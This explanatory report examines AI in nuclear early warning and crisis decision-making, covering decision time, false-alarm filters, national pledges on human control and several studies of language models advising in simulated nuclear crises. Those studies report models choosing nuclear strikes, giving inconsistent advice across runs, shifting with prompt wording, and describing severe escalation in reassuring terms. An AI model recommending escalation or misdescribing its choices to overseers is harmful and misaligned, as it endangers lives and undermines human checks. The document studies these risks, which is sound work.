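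Missiles fired from a submarine may arrive so quickly that the president has no time left to decide. The president could launch the silo-based missiles on warning, before they are destroyed, only by cutting short the assessment, which is where most of the human checking happens. Chambers and colleagues worry most about decision time in an attack on the national leadership, because the president's own survival could be in doubt during those minutes.

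Perroots, by contrast, had about nine days, or roughly 13,000 minutes, and waiting itself gave him information. Suppose a force preparing to attack had a 30 percent chance of doing so on any given day. Nine quiet days would then reduce the odds of an attack to about a twenty-fifth of their initial value. A president could learn even more by waiting half an hour, since by then everyone would know whether the attack was real, but might lose the silo-based missiles in that time.

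Official language can hide this difference. The 2011 instruction defined "strategic warning" as notice that might come minutes, hours, days or longer before hostilities begin. Hayes objects that this definition combines warning from intelligence with warning of missiles in flight.

### Does AI buy time?

Hays argues that well-designed AI could make warning data clearer and more certain, leaving time for longer conferences among more people. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) finds scholars divided. Some think that better and earlier detection would give leaders more time to consider a response, and the paper cites *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) among the works that see stabilising effects. Others fear that autonomous systems and AI will make decisions so quickly that a conflict escalates before anyone can step in.

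The time budget limits how far either side can be right about missile warning. Software can shorten the processing, assessment and briefing, but it can't slow a missile, bring it over a radar's horizon sooner or make a Minuteman climb faster. If software cut the assessment from six minutes to three and the president got the difference, the president's time would at least double, from Lewis's two or three minutes to five or six.

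But those three minutes would come from the duty officers, who handle warning data every day and can ask whether a sensor is working. They would go mostly to people with little practice, since Chambers and colleagues found that most of the people likely to advise a president on nuclear use had minimal exposure to the process. Moving time from experienced checkers to inexperienced ones could easily make the chain worse, even though the president would have longer to think.

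AI might help more by reducing the number of alarms that need a decision. Agahi describes software that would compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, and software that would look for patterns in sensor readings that suggest a malfunction. The second idea is especially promising because faulty equipment caused several past alarms, and two sensors agree wrongly when they share a fault. If such tools can dismiss an alarm early, nobody has to decide in the remaining minutes whether it is real.

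They would still not make a single alarm in a calm month believable. If AI cut the false-alarm rate in the example tenfold without missing any more attacks, such an alarm would be real about 9 percent of the time instead of 1 percent. Officers used to a better machine might also be less inclined to doubt its alarms. The new error rate would be hard to know, because a program trained on test launches and false tracks has had no real attack to learn from. Herbert Lin's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) argues that some of the risks are inherent in machine learning.

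A military may not use the time AI saves for human review. Hays warns that predictive software might suggest striking first before political leaders could examine the idea, and that pattern recognition could turn ambiguous signals into premature alerts. The electronic locks on most American warheads deliberately slow the process to allow for human oversight, which Hays notes is hard to reconcile with software built for speed. Admiral Correll, the head of US Strategic Command, wants machine learning for "decision and warfighting advantage", according to GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander*. Such an advantage usually means deciding faster than the enemy, and if both sides pursue it, neither will have more time to think.

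New weapons may also cancel out the minutes that AI gains. Chambers and colleagues expected advanced cruise missiles and fast manoeuvring weapons to be harder to detect in time.

AI has more to offer in the kind of warning that Perroots dealt with. Chambers and colleagues recommend better intelligence on signs of a coming attack, so that officials can begin consulting before any launch. A program that noticed such signs a day earlier would add more time than any improvement in radar processing. But its warning would also raise everyone's estimate of the chance of an attack, so if the warning was wrong, officials would be much more likely to believe the next false alarm. In the example, a mistaken shift from calm to crisis makes an alarm look 67 percent likely to be real when the true figure is 1 percent. AI that gives people more time could therefore still make a mistaken launch more likely.

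### Is launch on warning worth the risk?

This time pressure exists because the United States wants to be able to fire its silo-based missiles before an attack destroys them. Strategic Air Command suggested in a 1968 history, which the National Security Archive has published in part, that "a fire on warning doctrine was the best military answer" to submarine missiles aimed at the silos. Submarine missiles also leave the least time to check whether a warning is real.

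Chambers and colleagues make the fullest case for keeping the option of prompt launch, after 33 interviews with specialists, a workshop and two table-top exercises. They argue that it deters an attack in two ways. First, it makes Russian planners less confident that they could destroy the American missiles in their silos and leave the United States too weak to fight on. Second, it makes the American response fast and hard to predict. A Russian leader who knows an American president will have only minutes to decide must worry that the president will fire everything.

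They consider the danger of a mistaken launch extremely low. Analysts, independent sensors and conferences stand between a false alarm and a launch, and officers have recognised every past false warning before a president had to decide. If a warning showed an attack on only a few silos, hundreds of missiles would remain and the president would have little reason to hurry. The pressure to act quickly would be high only if the attack looked massive and likely to succeed. They worry more that leaders would misread the enemy's intentions during a real war, or that a president would hesitate when a prompt strike would have prevented further attacks.

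Critics reply that time pressure could start a war by accident. According to the Congressional Research Service, they cite the false warnings the United States has already received. Some strategists would scrap the land-based missiles altogether, which would remove the reason to rush a decision.

The critics can also cite the defenders' own evidence. Chambers and colleagues write that American submarines on patrol are highly survivable, and that Russia almost certainly could not destroy a large part of the American nuclear force. They add that successive administrations have made it policy not to rely on launch on warning. If so, an attacker already faces devastating retaliation, and the ability to launch the silo-based missiles before they are destroyed adds only a little deterrence.

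A further difficulty with the second part of the deterrence argument is that it treats the president's lack of time as an advantage. Automated launch systems take this logic to its extreme. Schwartz and Horowitz asked British members of Parliament and members of the public to react to imaginary Russian threats during an invasion of Estonia. They found some, but inconsistent, evidence that people took a nuclear threat more seriously when a machine would carry it out. They consider such systems incredibly dangerous and do not recommend them. But their results suggest that a government could gain something in a confrontation by weakening its own human check, and launch on warning offers a milder form of the same gain.

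A rough calculation shows how reliable the human check must be. Suppose the option halves the monthly chance of an attack, from 2 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000, while the monthly chance of a false alarm stays at 1 percent. If a mistaken launch is as bad as a deliberate attack, the option does more good than harm only if people would launch on fewer than 1 in 100 false alarms. The record of past false alarms is far too short to show that people are this reliable. If a surprise attack is a hundred times less likely than assumed here, as it may well be, the limit falls to 1 in 10,000.

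These numbers are invented, but the pattern holds for any others. The option can't prevent more attacks than would otherwise happen, so the rarer such attacks are, the smaller the risk of a mistaken launch has to be for the option to make sense. Defenders of the option who call a massive surprise attack extremely unlikely can therefore justify only a very small risk of accidental launch.

The critics therefore have the stronger argument against launching on sensor evidence alone, as long as submarines remain hard to find. The best counterargument is that surviving missiles are useless if the command system fails and nobody can order their launch. A president who expected to be killed or cut off within minutes might feel forced to act on an alarm even if every submarine were safe at sea.

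## How do AI models behave in simulated nuclear crises?

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of how AI would advise a government in a nuclear crisis. The researchers gave 151 short scenarios to eight language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, from American and Chinese developers. In 76 of the scenarios, a nuclear-armed state must decide how far to escalate. The model could recommend no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear force. The researchers varied the country, added alarming sentences to some versions, shuffled the options and asked every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers.

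All eight models recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2 percent of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Nuclear threats were much more common. Threats and use together made up 8 percent of answers for the most restrained model, Baidu's ERNIE, and 23 percent for the least restrained, Zhipu's GLM. Picking at random would have given 40 percent. No human experts answered the same questions, so it is hard to say whether 23 percent is high.

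The inconsistency is more worrying for anyone who has to check such advice. All five answers to the same escalation question agreed only 43 percent of the time. For 24 percent of the questions, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asked once would see one recommendation with reasons, but no sign that another run might contradict it. Asking several times would reveal the inconsistency, but not a mistake that the model makes every time.

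The models' choices also depended on which country they were advising. In otherwise identical scenarios, they chose nuclear options 31 percent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States. The difference isn't necessarily bias, because some countries do threaten to use nuclear weapons early.

### Twenty-one games

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested models by having them play out whole crises against each other. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the Cold War superpowers, in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each turn, both players announced an intention and then secretly chose one of 30 actions, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action did not have to match the announcement.

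Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95 percent of the games, which would be 20 of the 21, but this may be an overcount. Each action had a hidden score, and Payne counted any score of 450 or more as tactical use. A threat to destroy cities scored 850, so a player who only made threats would apparently count as having used nuclear weapons. Payne mentions three cases of such threats before anyone had used a weapon, so the number of games with actual nuclear use could be as low as 17. Accidents might lower it further, because the rules sometimes replaced a player's choice with a more violent one, and Payne's totals include at least some of these accidents. Most of the games probably still involved a deliberate nuclear strike.

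The paper also contradicts itself about all-out nuclear war. According to some footnotes, GPT-5.2 chose it, but the main text explains that GPT-5.2 twice chose a less extreme action, which an accident then escalated to all-out war. The main text is probably right, since it names the two actions, and both were close enough to the top of the scale for an accident to have this effect. Gemini was the only model to choose all-out war deliberately, and it did so once.

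In games against other models, GPT-5.2 lost all four without a deadline but won six of eight with one, and its median peak score rose from 175 to 900. Such a change would be alarming in missile warning, where there is always a deadline. However, the deadline games also had different stories, including one in which defeat meant the destruction of the regime, and Payne acknowledges that the design cannot fully separate the two effects.

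No model chose any of the eight conciliatory actions, even when losing. Payne finds this "somewhat alarming", but the rules may explain part of it. The player who took the more forceful action gained territory, and territory decided who won. A real concession can make both sides safer, but the game had no way to reward that.

### The same model with different rules

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested nine models on a single decision in the last round of a board game. Each model advised a country with nuclear weapons whose opponent had none. Launching would win the game immediately, and the opponent could not retaliate. The prompt told the model that its leaders expected it to win, and did not mention civilians or ethics. Touchent presented the decision as a game because several models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike.

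GPT-5.2 took part in all three studies, with very different results.

| Study | Choices | How to win | Nuclear use by GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Five policies, one decision | No winner | Under 0.01% of answers |
| Payne | 30 actions, up to 40 turns | Gain territory | 9 of 14 times it played, by Payne's threshold |
| Touchent | 11 levels of pressure, one decision | Control more of a resource, or launch | 93–100% of runs |

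Comparing these rows suggests that a model's restraint depends heavily on what its user has told it to achieve, so a good score on one test does not guarantee restraint on another. Touchent's prompt, which a defence ministry would presumably not write, made launching the surest way to win, so a model needed some other reason to refuse. Some models raised moral objections that the prompt had left out, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, when prompted in Japanese, argued that conventional force was enough. GPT-5.2 hardly ever refused, even when it was already winning comfortably.

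Small changes in wording can also matter. When its side was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 percent of runs in English and in none in Japanese. Touchent then kept the prompt in English and told the model which language to reason in. It launched in 37 percent of runs when told to reason in Japanese and 93 percent when told to reason in English. Touchent attributes the restraint to the Japanese language and finds that the model raised the "moral cost" of a launch unprompted. But the English result is at least as strange, because telling the model to reason in the language of the prompt more than doubled the launch rate. Each figure comes from only 30 runs, and five of the nine models launched most of the time in every language.

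In the benchmark, by contrast, sentences that described a threat to national survival and raised the option of a nuclear strike increased the rate of nuclear recommendations by at most 8 percentage points. Alarming language may therefore matter less than the goal and the rules, though the studies differ in too many other ways to be sure.

The list of options also limits what a model can recommend. Four of the benchmark's five escalation options involve force or the threat of it, and none lets the model ask for more information. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of questions, the models chose it in 12 of 64 escalation answers. Across all topics, the models mostly used it to combine the listed options or attach conditions to them.

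### Comparisons with people

The worry that machines would be quicker to use nuclear weapons is older than language models. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) reports that early American attempts to replace human players with computers in wargames led to more "rational" play and more nuclear use.

The first well-known test of language models was Rivera and colleagues' *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024). In each simulation, one model played eight countries for 14 days, choosing from 27 actions scored for escalation, from −2 for steps such as peace talks to 60 for a nuclear attack. All five models escalated, sometimes suddenly, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. A version of GPT-4 without the usual training on human feedback escalated the most.

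Unlike Rivera and colleagues, Lamparth and colleagues compared the models with human players. In their study, 48 teams made up of 214 national security experts played through a crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan. Three OpenAI models played the same game, which had no nuclear options. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, GPT-4 matched them on 10 and GPT-4o on nine. All three models were more likely than the experts to order forces to hold fire unless fired upon, but two of them were also more willing to let an AI weapon select targets. Payne's summary that the models were "significantly more aggressive" than people is therefore too simple.

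The models were much worse at imitating disagreement. Lamparth and colleagues had each model write a discussion among team members, and these discussions showed a "farcical harmony". Describing the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference. A government that used such a model to simulate a debate among advisers would probably get the same opinion from each of them.

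Newer models almost never recommend nuclear use in the benchmark's one-off questions. In Payne's games, they also tracked their opponents' habits in detail and often accurately. But newer models still escalate in longer games, and their advice still varies between runs. Fujimoto and Benz cite a 2025 test of 12 models by Xu and colleagues, in which better reasoning did not reduce the risk of catastrophic choices. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have released newer models than any in these studies, so even the 2026 results may be out of date.

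The newer models do not clearly behave more like human players either. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik et al., 2026) compared six of them with teams of students in four simulations, none of them about nuclear war. The models made the same choice as the students 25 to 54 percent of the time in the first round. In the second round this fell to between 16 and 33 percent, about what random guessing would achieve with three to six options per decision. Students may not decide as generals would, and the study did not measure how often two teams of students would agree with each other.

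Solopova and colleagues also found that the models explained their choices mostly in terms of cooperation and stability, even as the choices became more severe. In one of Payne's games, GPT-5.2 similarly described a series of nuclear strikes as "strictly limited to military targets". People checking such advice should therefore look at the recommended action before the reasons for it.

### Advisers and classifiers

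These simulations don't show how well AI can recognise a missile. The false-track filter that the US Space Force has been developing is a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, in this case real or false tracks. Most tracks have a right answer, so testers can count false alarms and missed launches. The program isn't instructed to win or given a list of policies to choose from.

A language model's policy recommendations usually can't be tested against a right answer. GPT-5.2's launches in a board game are no reason to distrust the filter, which did well in its own tests, but those tests don't justify trusting a language model's advice about war. The two kinds of error could still combine if a language model wrote a summary that included the filter's output, because it might describe a doubtful track as a confirmed one. Testing each program separately would not reveal this.

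### Would a machine be calmer?

The case for relying more on machines starts with human weaknesses. An officer may be tired or afraid of blame, and a president might expect to die within minutes. A model has no life or career to protect. Testers can also give it the same alarm ten thousand times before anyone relies on it, whereas an officer may face one serious alarm in a career.

Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, offer some evidence that users can make a model less likely to escalate without technical skill. They repeated part of Rivera and colleagues' experiment with a small model from Mistral, running each version ten times. Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's output is, cut the average escalation score from 6.37 to 3.33. Asking the model to think about de-escalation before acting cut it to 2.76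 and eliminated nuclear attacks. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature.

This result weakens the claim that language models are bound to escalate. But if fewer than 50 words can make a model calmer, a different 50 words could presumably make it more aggressive. The score also counts all escalation as bad, so it doesn't separate wise restraint from a failure to respond to a real attack. Elbaum and Panter acknowledge that they did not measure whether the countries achieved their other goals.

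The most consistent model in the benchmark, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was also the most likely to recommend using nuclear weapons. It gave the same answer all five times for 72 percent of the escalation questions. If all command posts relied on the same consistent model, they would make the same mistakes, and their agreement could look like independent confirmation.

Payne suggests that models may treat nuclear weapons as ordinary tools because they lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev during the Cuban missile crisis. He also suggests that they may have learned this attitude from Cold War writing on strategy. These experiments cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

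No study here compares a model with a frightened officer, so a well-designed system might still be calmer. Even the experts in Lamparth and colleagues' study were playing a game in safety.

### Has anyone tested a model on a report like the one Perroots read?

None of these studies does so, and no published test of this kind seems to exist. One of the benchmark's 76 escalation scenarios might describe a similar situation, since the experts who wrote them drew on research into past crises. Even then, the model would have to choose a policy from the list, whereas Perroots said that the evidence was too thin and that they should keep watching.

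Payne's "First Strike" scenario comes closest to Perroots's situation in 1983. Each player learns that the other side is preparing a nuclear attack and may launch within hours. In one game, Claude suggested that both sides "may be misreading defensive preparations" as preparations to attack, and chose to de-escalate. Perroots did not raise this possibility with Minter. In another game with the same scenario, Gemini chose all-out war by the fourth turn. But the players read in their briefing that the intelligence agencies have "high confidence" and that whoever hesitates faces annihilation. Perroots had to judge whether the evidence pointed to an attack at all, while Payne's players are largely given the answer before the game begins.

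*When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) is closer to intelligence work because it examines how models reason about an unfolding crisis using only the information available at the time. It also cites earlier research in which models revised their forecasts too little and too inconsistently when new evidence arrived. That would be a serious weakness in indications and warning, where a second report may change the meaning of the first.

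Giving a model the 1983 reports would be an unfair test, because its training data probably includes accounts of Able Archer and the fact that no war followed. Telling a model to ignore what it learned in training does not reliably work, according to other research cited in the same paper. A better test would use invented reports that fit several explanations, arrive late and leave gaps. The model could ask for more information, and officers would judge the same reports. Some cases would have to involve a real attack, because a model that always advised waiting would have been right in 1983.

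## What have nuclear-armed states promised about human control?

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have publicly supported some form of human control over nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* collects statements from the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan, and has no entry for Israel or North Korea. The statements are worded similarly but cover different steps between a sensor reading and a launch order.

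| Government | Text | What people are to control |
|---|---|---|
| US, Britain, France | Joint working paper, August 2022 | "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use |
| US, China | Biden-Xi statement, November 2024 | "the decision to use nuclear weapons" |
| US | Section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal 2025 | "execution of decisions by the President" |
| China | White paper, November 2025 | "all relevant weapons systems" |
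| India | Statement in Geneva, February 2026 | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons" |
| US | Report to the treaty conference, May 2026 | "informing and executing the President's decisions" to start or end nuclear use |
| Russia | Report to the treaty conference, May 2026 | People play "a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" |
| Pakistan | Submission to the UN on military AI | "nuclear weapons employment decisions" |

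The United States, Britain and France made the broadest commitment to human control in 2022, at a review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. A 2024 summit on military AI in South Korea adopted nearly the same wording, which all three countries and Pakistan endorsed. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on a much narrower commitment, presumably because both rivals could accept it.

In Section 1638, Congress wrote that the use of AI "should not compromise" the principle that people must take positive action to carry out a president's nuclear decision. The section covers the steps after the president decides, but not the information that led to the decision.

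China's white paper gives people "the ultimate responsibility" and puts weapons under human control "to prevent unauthorized actions". It describes the danger of a weapon acting without orders, but not of a leader giving a bad order because of a bad warning. Pakistan's submission supports the principle and urges the nuclear-weapon states to endorse it, but does not describe Pakistan's own arrangements.

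The American wording has also changed. In October 2022 the Biden administration promised a human in the loop "for all actions critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions. The Trump administration's report of May 2026 promises a human in the loop "in all cases" for "informing and executing" those decisions. The older text apparently requires a person at every critical step, while the newer one might require only one person somewhere in the process. The difference may just be loose drafting, and the Arms Control Association treats the report as a reaffirmation.

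Most of these texts are policy statements that a later government could drop. American diplomats have already dropped the "informing and executing" formula from the US-led declaration on responsible military AI. The formula appeared in a 2023 draft but is not in the current version, according to Kimball (2026) in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*.

### The decision and the warning behind it

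Suppose a program merges radar returns with intelligence reports, rates an attack as 97 percent likely and drafts three responses. The president has four minutes to choose one. Because a human made the decision to use nuclear weapons, it would be consistent with both the Biden-Xi statement and India's own commitment.

Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, warns that commanders under pressure may receive "algorithm-generated menus of response options". Writing about military AI more broadly, Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, call "human-in-the-loop" a vague description because a system that advises commanders can shape a lethal decision without carrying it out. They propose extra oversight whenever machine learning contributes to decisions or advice on lethal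 force, even if a person has the final say.

The American formula applies to early warning because it covers "informing" the decision, but it is unclear what it requires there. The Pentagon's 2012 definition of a human in the loop concerns weapons that need an operator to select and authorise specific targets. A warning program doesn't engage targets, so the definition doesn't help determine what the person must approve. It could be each track, each alert, the summary that goes to the president, or only the decision to install the software.

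If the Space Force's planned filter hides the tracks it rates as false, officials could still argue that it keeps the promise of human control, because one person chose the threshold and another reads the rest. They could also argue that discarding one track among thousands is not a "critical" action. It would be critical only if the track was a real missile, and nobody would know that at the time.

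American practice suggests that the pledge is not meant to keep AI out of this work. Kimball quotes the head of US Strategic Command, who told Congress in March 2026, two months before the US report, that AI and machine learning were "now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission" and helped to interpret vast streams of data. It is unclear from the statement whether any of that data is used for nuclear warning. Using AI this way is consistent with the pledge as long as people check what the software produces, but the pledge doesn't specify how carefully they must check. According to the Arms Control Association, there were no agreed definitions or guidelines as of July 2026, and the major nuclear powers were not discussing how to put the principle into practice.

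### Russia's objection to "meaningful human control"

Campaigners and many governments want military AI to remain under "meaningful human control", a phrase meant to rule out arrangements in which a person merely clicks to approve. Russia opposes putting the phrase into international agreements. In comments to the United Nations in December 2024, it accepted human control as "an important constraint" on weapons that use AI and said that the human decision-maker bears responsibility for using force. But it rejected "meaningful human control", "context-appropriate human control and judgement" and a group of technical terms that included reliability and explainability because, it said, they have no clear definition in international law.

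Russia's complaint is reasonable, because two governments could sign a treaty requiring meaningful control and mean entirely different things by it. Kimball makes a similar complaint about "in the loop". But the usual remedy for an undefined term is to negotiate a definition. Leaving out every term that describes the quality of control makes it impossible to accuse anyone of having too little. Russia's own assurance that people play a "decisive role" is no more precise than "meaningful control".

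Russia's objection also makes it harder to write a common text. In its submission, for example, Pakistan asks all nuclear-weapon states to endorse "meaningful human control" over nuclear use, a phrase Russia does not want in an agreement.

### The vote at the United Nations

On December 1, 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on AI in nuclear command systems by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. No nuclear-armed state voted for it. RSIS (2026), a research school in Singapore, reports that France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, Britain and the United States voted against, while China, India and Pakistan abstained. Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic also voted against, according to the United Nations. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports a similar committee vote on November 6, of 115 to 8 with 44 abstentions.

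Some governments that had promised human control voted against the UN General Assembly resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), which goes well beyond their promises. It demands human control and oversight of the whole nuclear command system, including its communications, and not just of the decision to fire. It urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies that put this into practice and to tell other countries how they do so, "without prejudice to national security". It also calls the total elimination of nuclear weapons the only absolute guarantee against their use. A government could object to the disarmament language or the disclosure and still intend to keep its own pledge.

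The vote therefore suggests that these governments don't want outsiders to define or inspect their arrangements, but it is poor evidence that they want machines to launch missiles. The Assembly put the subject on the provisional agenda of its next session, which opened in September 2026.

### What changed in late 2026

In September the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI, and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that the dialogue was due to meet by November. The passages from the two governments' announcements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) describe the dialogue as an exchange of views on risks and benefits and do not mention nuclear weapons.

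Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin then met in Shenzhen on November 19. In the *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (Xinhua, 2026), they reaffirm that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and promise a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The declaration does not mention AI or human control. It also sets no time frame for the dialogue and makes no arms-control commitments (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026).

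A day later Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, told CNBC that Trump and Xi had also reached an agreement on military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and that no major operation should be launched "without a human being involved". These differences in wording matter for early warning because an order to raise alert levels is a military decision, but it may not count as a major action and does not launch an operation.

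If Bessent's account is right, the agreement covers much more than the 2024 statement, which was only about nuclear weapons. But "involved" is weaker than "control", and an interview is a weak basis for an international commitment. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that, more than a week after the summit, neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

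Separate UN talks on autonomous conventional weapons ended the same week with a plan to develop rules by 2028. Russia's opposition weakened the outcome, according to AP's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). States gained more forums for discussing human control that autumn, but they published no text that defines it.

### Perimeter

A government that pledges human control may still have reasons to automate. One reason is the fear that an enemy will kill its leaders before they can order retaliation. Schwartz and Horowitz describe Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", a system the Soviet Union built for this case during the Cold War.

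Once switched on, Perimeter used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to monitor Soviet territory for nuclear explosions. If it detected one, it checked whether a communications link to the leadership was still working. If the link had failed, the system treated the leaders as dead and passed the authority to launch to a lower-ranking officer in a protected bunker.

Perimeter was therefore only semi-automatic, and the officer's presence would satisfy a pledge that people must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. But he would have been in a terrible position to make that decision. He could not have asked his superiors anything, because he received the authority only when contact with them was lost. He would have had to judge whether they were dead or a cable had failed, knowing that the system was already operating as if they were dead.

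The design had an advantage over launch on warning because it required explosions, so sunlight on clouds could not have triggered it. A leader who trusted it could also wait during a doubtful alarm, because retaliation no longer depended on his surviving the next half hour. The danger came from rarer events, such as a nuclear accident or a single unauthorised strike that coincided with a communications failure.

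### The case for an American version

In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in War on the Rocks that the United States might need "an automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence". As Schwartz and Horowitz summarise the case, new weapons such as hypersonic missiles, stealthy cruise missiles and nuclear-armed underwater drones leave less time to respond, so an attacker might destroy the American command system before a president could act. An attacker who knew that retaliation would follow anyway would have less to gain from striking first.

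A missile fired from a submarine may indeed leave a president no time to respond, but much depends on what triggers the system. A system that waited for nuclear explosions would share Perimeter's main advantage, while one that had to respond before the first warheads landed would rely on early-warning sensors, with no person to question their warnings.

The invented false-alarm figures used earlier illustrate the danger. With a 1 percent chance of a false alarm each month, a machine that fired on every alarm would start a war by mistake after about eight years on average. Requiring two fully independent sensors to agree would raise the average to more than 800 years. If a fifth of the first sensor's false alarms also set off the second, the average would fall to about 40 years. The machine's builders would have to know how independent the sensors were before relying on it.

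Jessica Cox and Heather Williams argue that AI could strengthen nuclear stability, but they still think people should always remain in the loop for targeting and using nuclear weapons.

### Would an automated threat work better?

Besides deterring a first strike, which is a defensive aim, automation might help a government get its way in a confrontation. The economist Thomas Schelling compared such confrontations to a game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to. A leader's threat to start a nuclear war is hard to believe because carrying it out would be suicidal. Handing the decision to a computer could make the threat easier to believe, because a computer has no instinct for self-preservation and the leader could no longer back down.

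Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea in their three British surveys, which described an imaginary Russian invasion of Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. Participants first read a vague warning from Putin, who told NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces but did not mention nuclear weapons. They then read an explicit threat to fire at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO used either. In one version Putin would give the order, and in the other an AI system would launch automatically if Russia's early-warning systems detected a NATO missile or strike aircraft.

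Each member of the public saw one of the two explicit threats. Because there were so few members of Parliament (MPs), each MP saw both, in random order. Everyone estimated how likely Russia was to use a nuclear weapon if NATO ignored the threat, and said whether they would support ignoring it. The table compares the automated threat with the one Putin would carry out himself.

| | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | MPs, October 2024 |
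|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| Was nuclear use thought more likely? | Yes, by 12 points | Yes | No clear difference |
| Were people less willing to defy the threat? | Yes | No clear difference | Yes, by about 9 points |
| Was an accidental launch thought more likely? | Yes, by 13 points | Yes | No clear difference |

In the first survey, 20 percent of those who read the automated threat strongly opposed defying it, compared with 11 percent of those who read the other version. But the survey's wording was heavy-handed. Participants learned that "a computer—rather than Putin" would make the final decision, a line Schwartz and Horowitz removed from the later surveys. In the second survey, the public still found the automated threat more believable but was not clearly more willing to give in.

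The MPs showed the reverse pattern. They put the chance of nuclear use at about 39 percent under both explicit threats, yet were less willing to defy the automated one. This doesn't fit the steering-wheel theory well, because in that theory automation makes people back down by making the threat more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was involved, and so more anxious to avoid the worst outcome. Or the MPs may have thought that backing down from an automated threat would be easier to explain to voters.

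Either explanation is possible, but a nine-point difference among 117 MPs is only about ten people, too few to base a theory of nuclear coercion on. The clearest result in all three surveys was that explicit nuclear threats were more believable than the vague warning and made people less willing to defy Russia, whether a person or a machine would carry them out.

Participants in the scenario also read that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was switched on, which removed the main practical difficulty with an automated threat. In a real crisis, a leader could announce that a computer was in charge while secretly keeping the power to stop it, and the other side would have trouble knowing. Schwartz and Horowitz acknowledge that this uncertainty could make the threat less effective.

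Threats also had drawbacks for the government making them. In the first survey, explicit nuclear threats made the British public more afraid of Russia, more willing to raise defence spending significantly and less willing to give up Britain's own nuclear weapons. Most of these drawbacks would come years later, while any advantage would come during the crisis, so a leader who was losing a confrontation might accept them.

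Schwartz and Horowitz suggest international limits on AI in nuclear command as one way to reduce the temptation to hand launch decisions to a computer. The existing pledges may help a little, because a leader who did this publicly would be openly breaking them. They do much less to prevent a government from gradually automating its warning system. Gradual automation saves time and staff, even though it offers no advantage in a game of chicken, and a government could pursue it while truthfully saying that a person still makes the final decision.

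## What would make a human check more reliable?

A government can leave a decision to an officer and still give him nothing to check a warning against. Several proposals try to fix this, most of them in response to failures that have already happened in warning centres or air defence. Hardly any have been publicly tested on people who watch for nuclear attacks, so there is little public evidence of how much they would help.

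Shanahan (2026), a retired US Air Force general, argued in *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration* that the greatest danger may come from AI "shaping what commanders believe to be true", more than from AI with direct authority over weapons. If he is right, efforts to make a human check more reliable should start with the evidence that reaches the officer.

### Keeping one channel free of the AI

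If one program merges the satellite and radar data and sends the result to every command post, officers who phone each other to compare screens will be comparing copies of the same output. To prevent this, radar readings could also go straight to a separate display running conventional software, and the radar crew could report what they see before hearing about the satellite alert.

The best evidence for a separate channel is the false alarm of November 1979, which officers caught by checking sensor data that had bypassed NORAD's computer. Herbert Lin argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* that an AI combining all the warning data would almost certainly have taken the alarm for a real attack, because realistic test data contains everything the sensors would show. He concludes that someone had to look outside the sensor data. But the officers did use sensor data, and an AI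 with the same direct feeds might well have noticed that they contradicted the computer. With only the data from NORAD's computer, neither an AI nor a person would have had much chance of catching the error.

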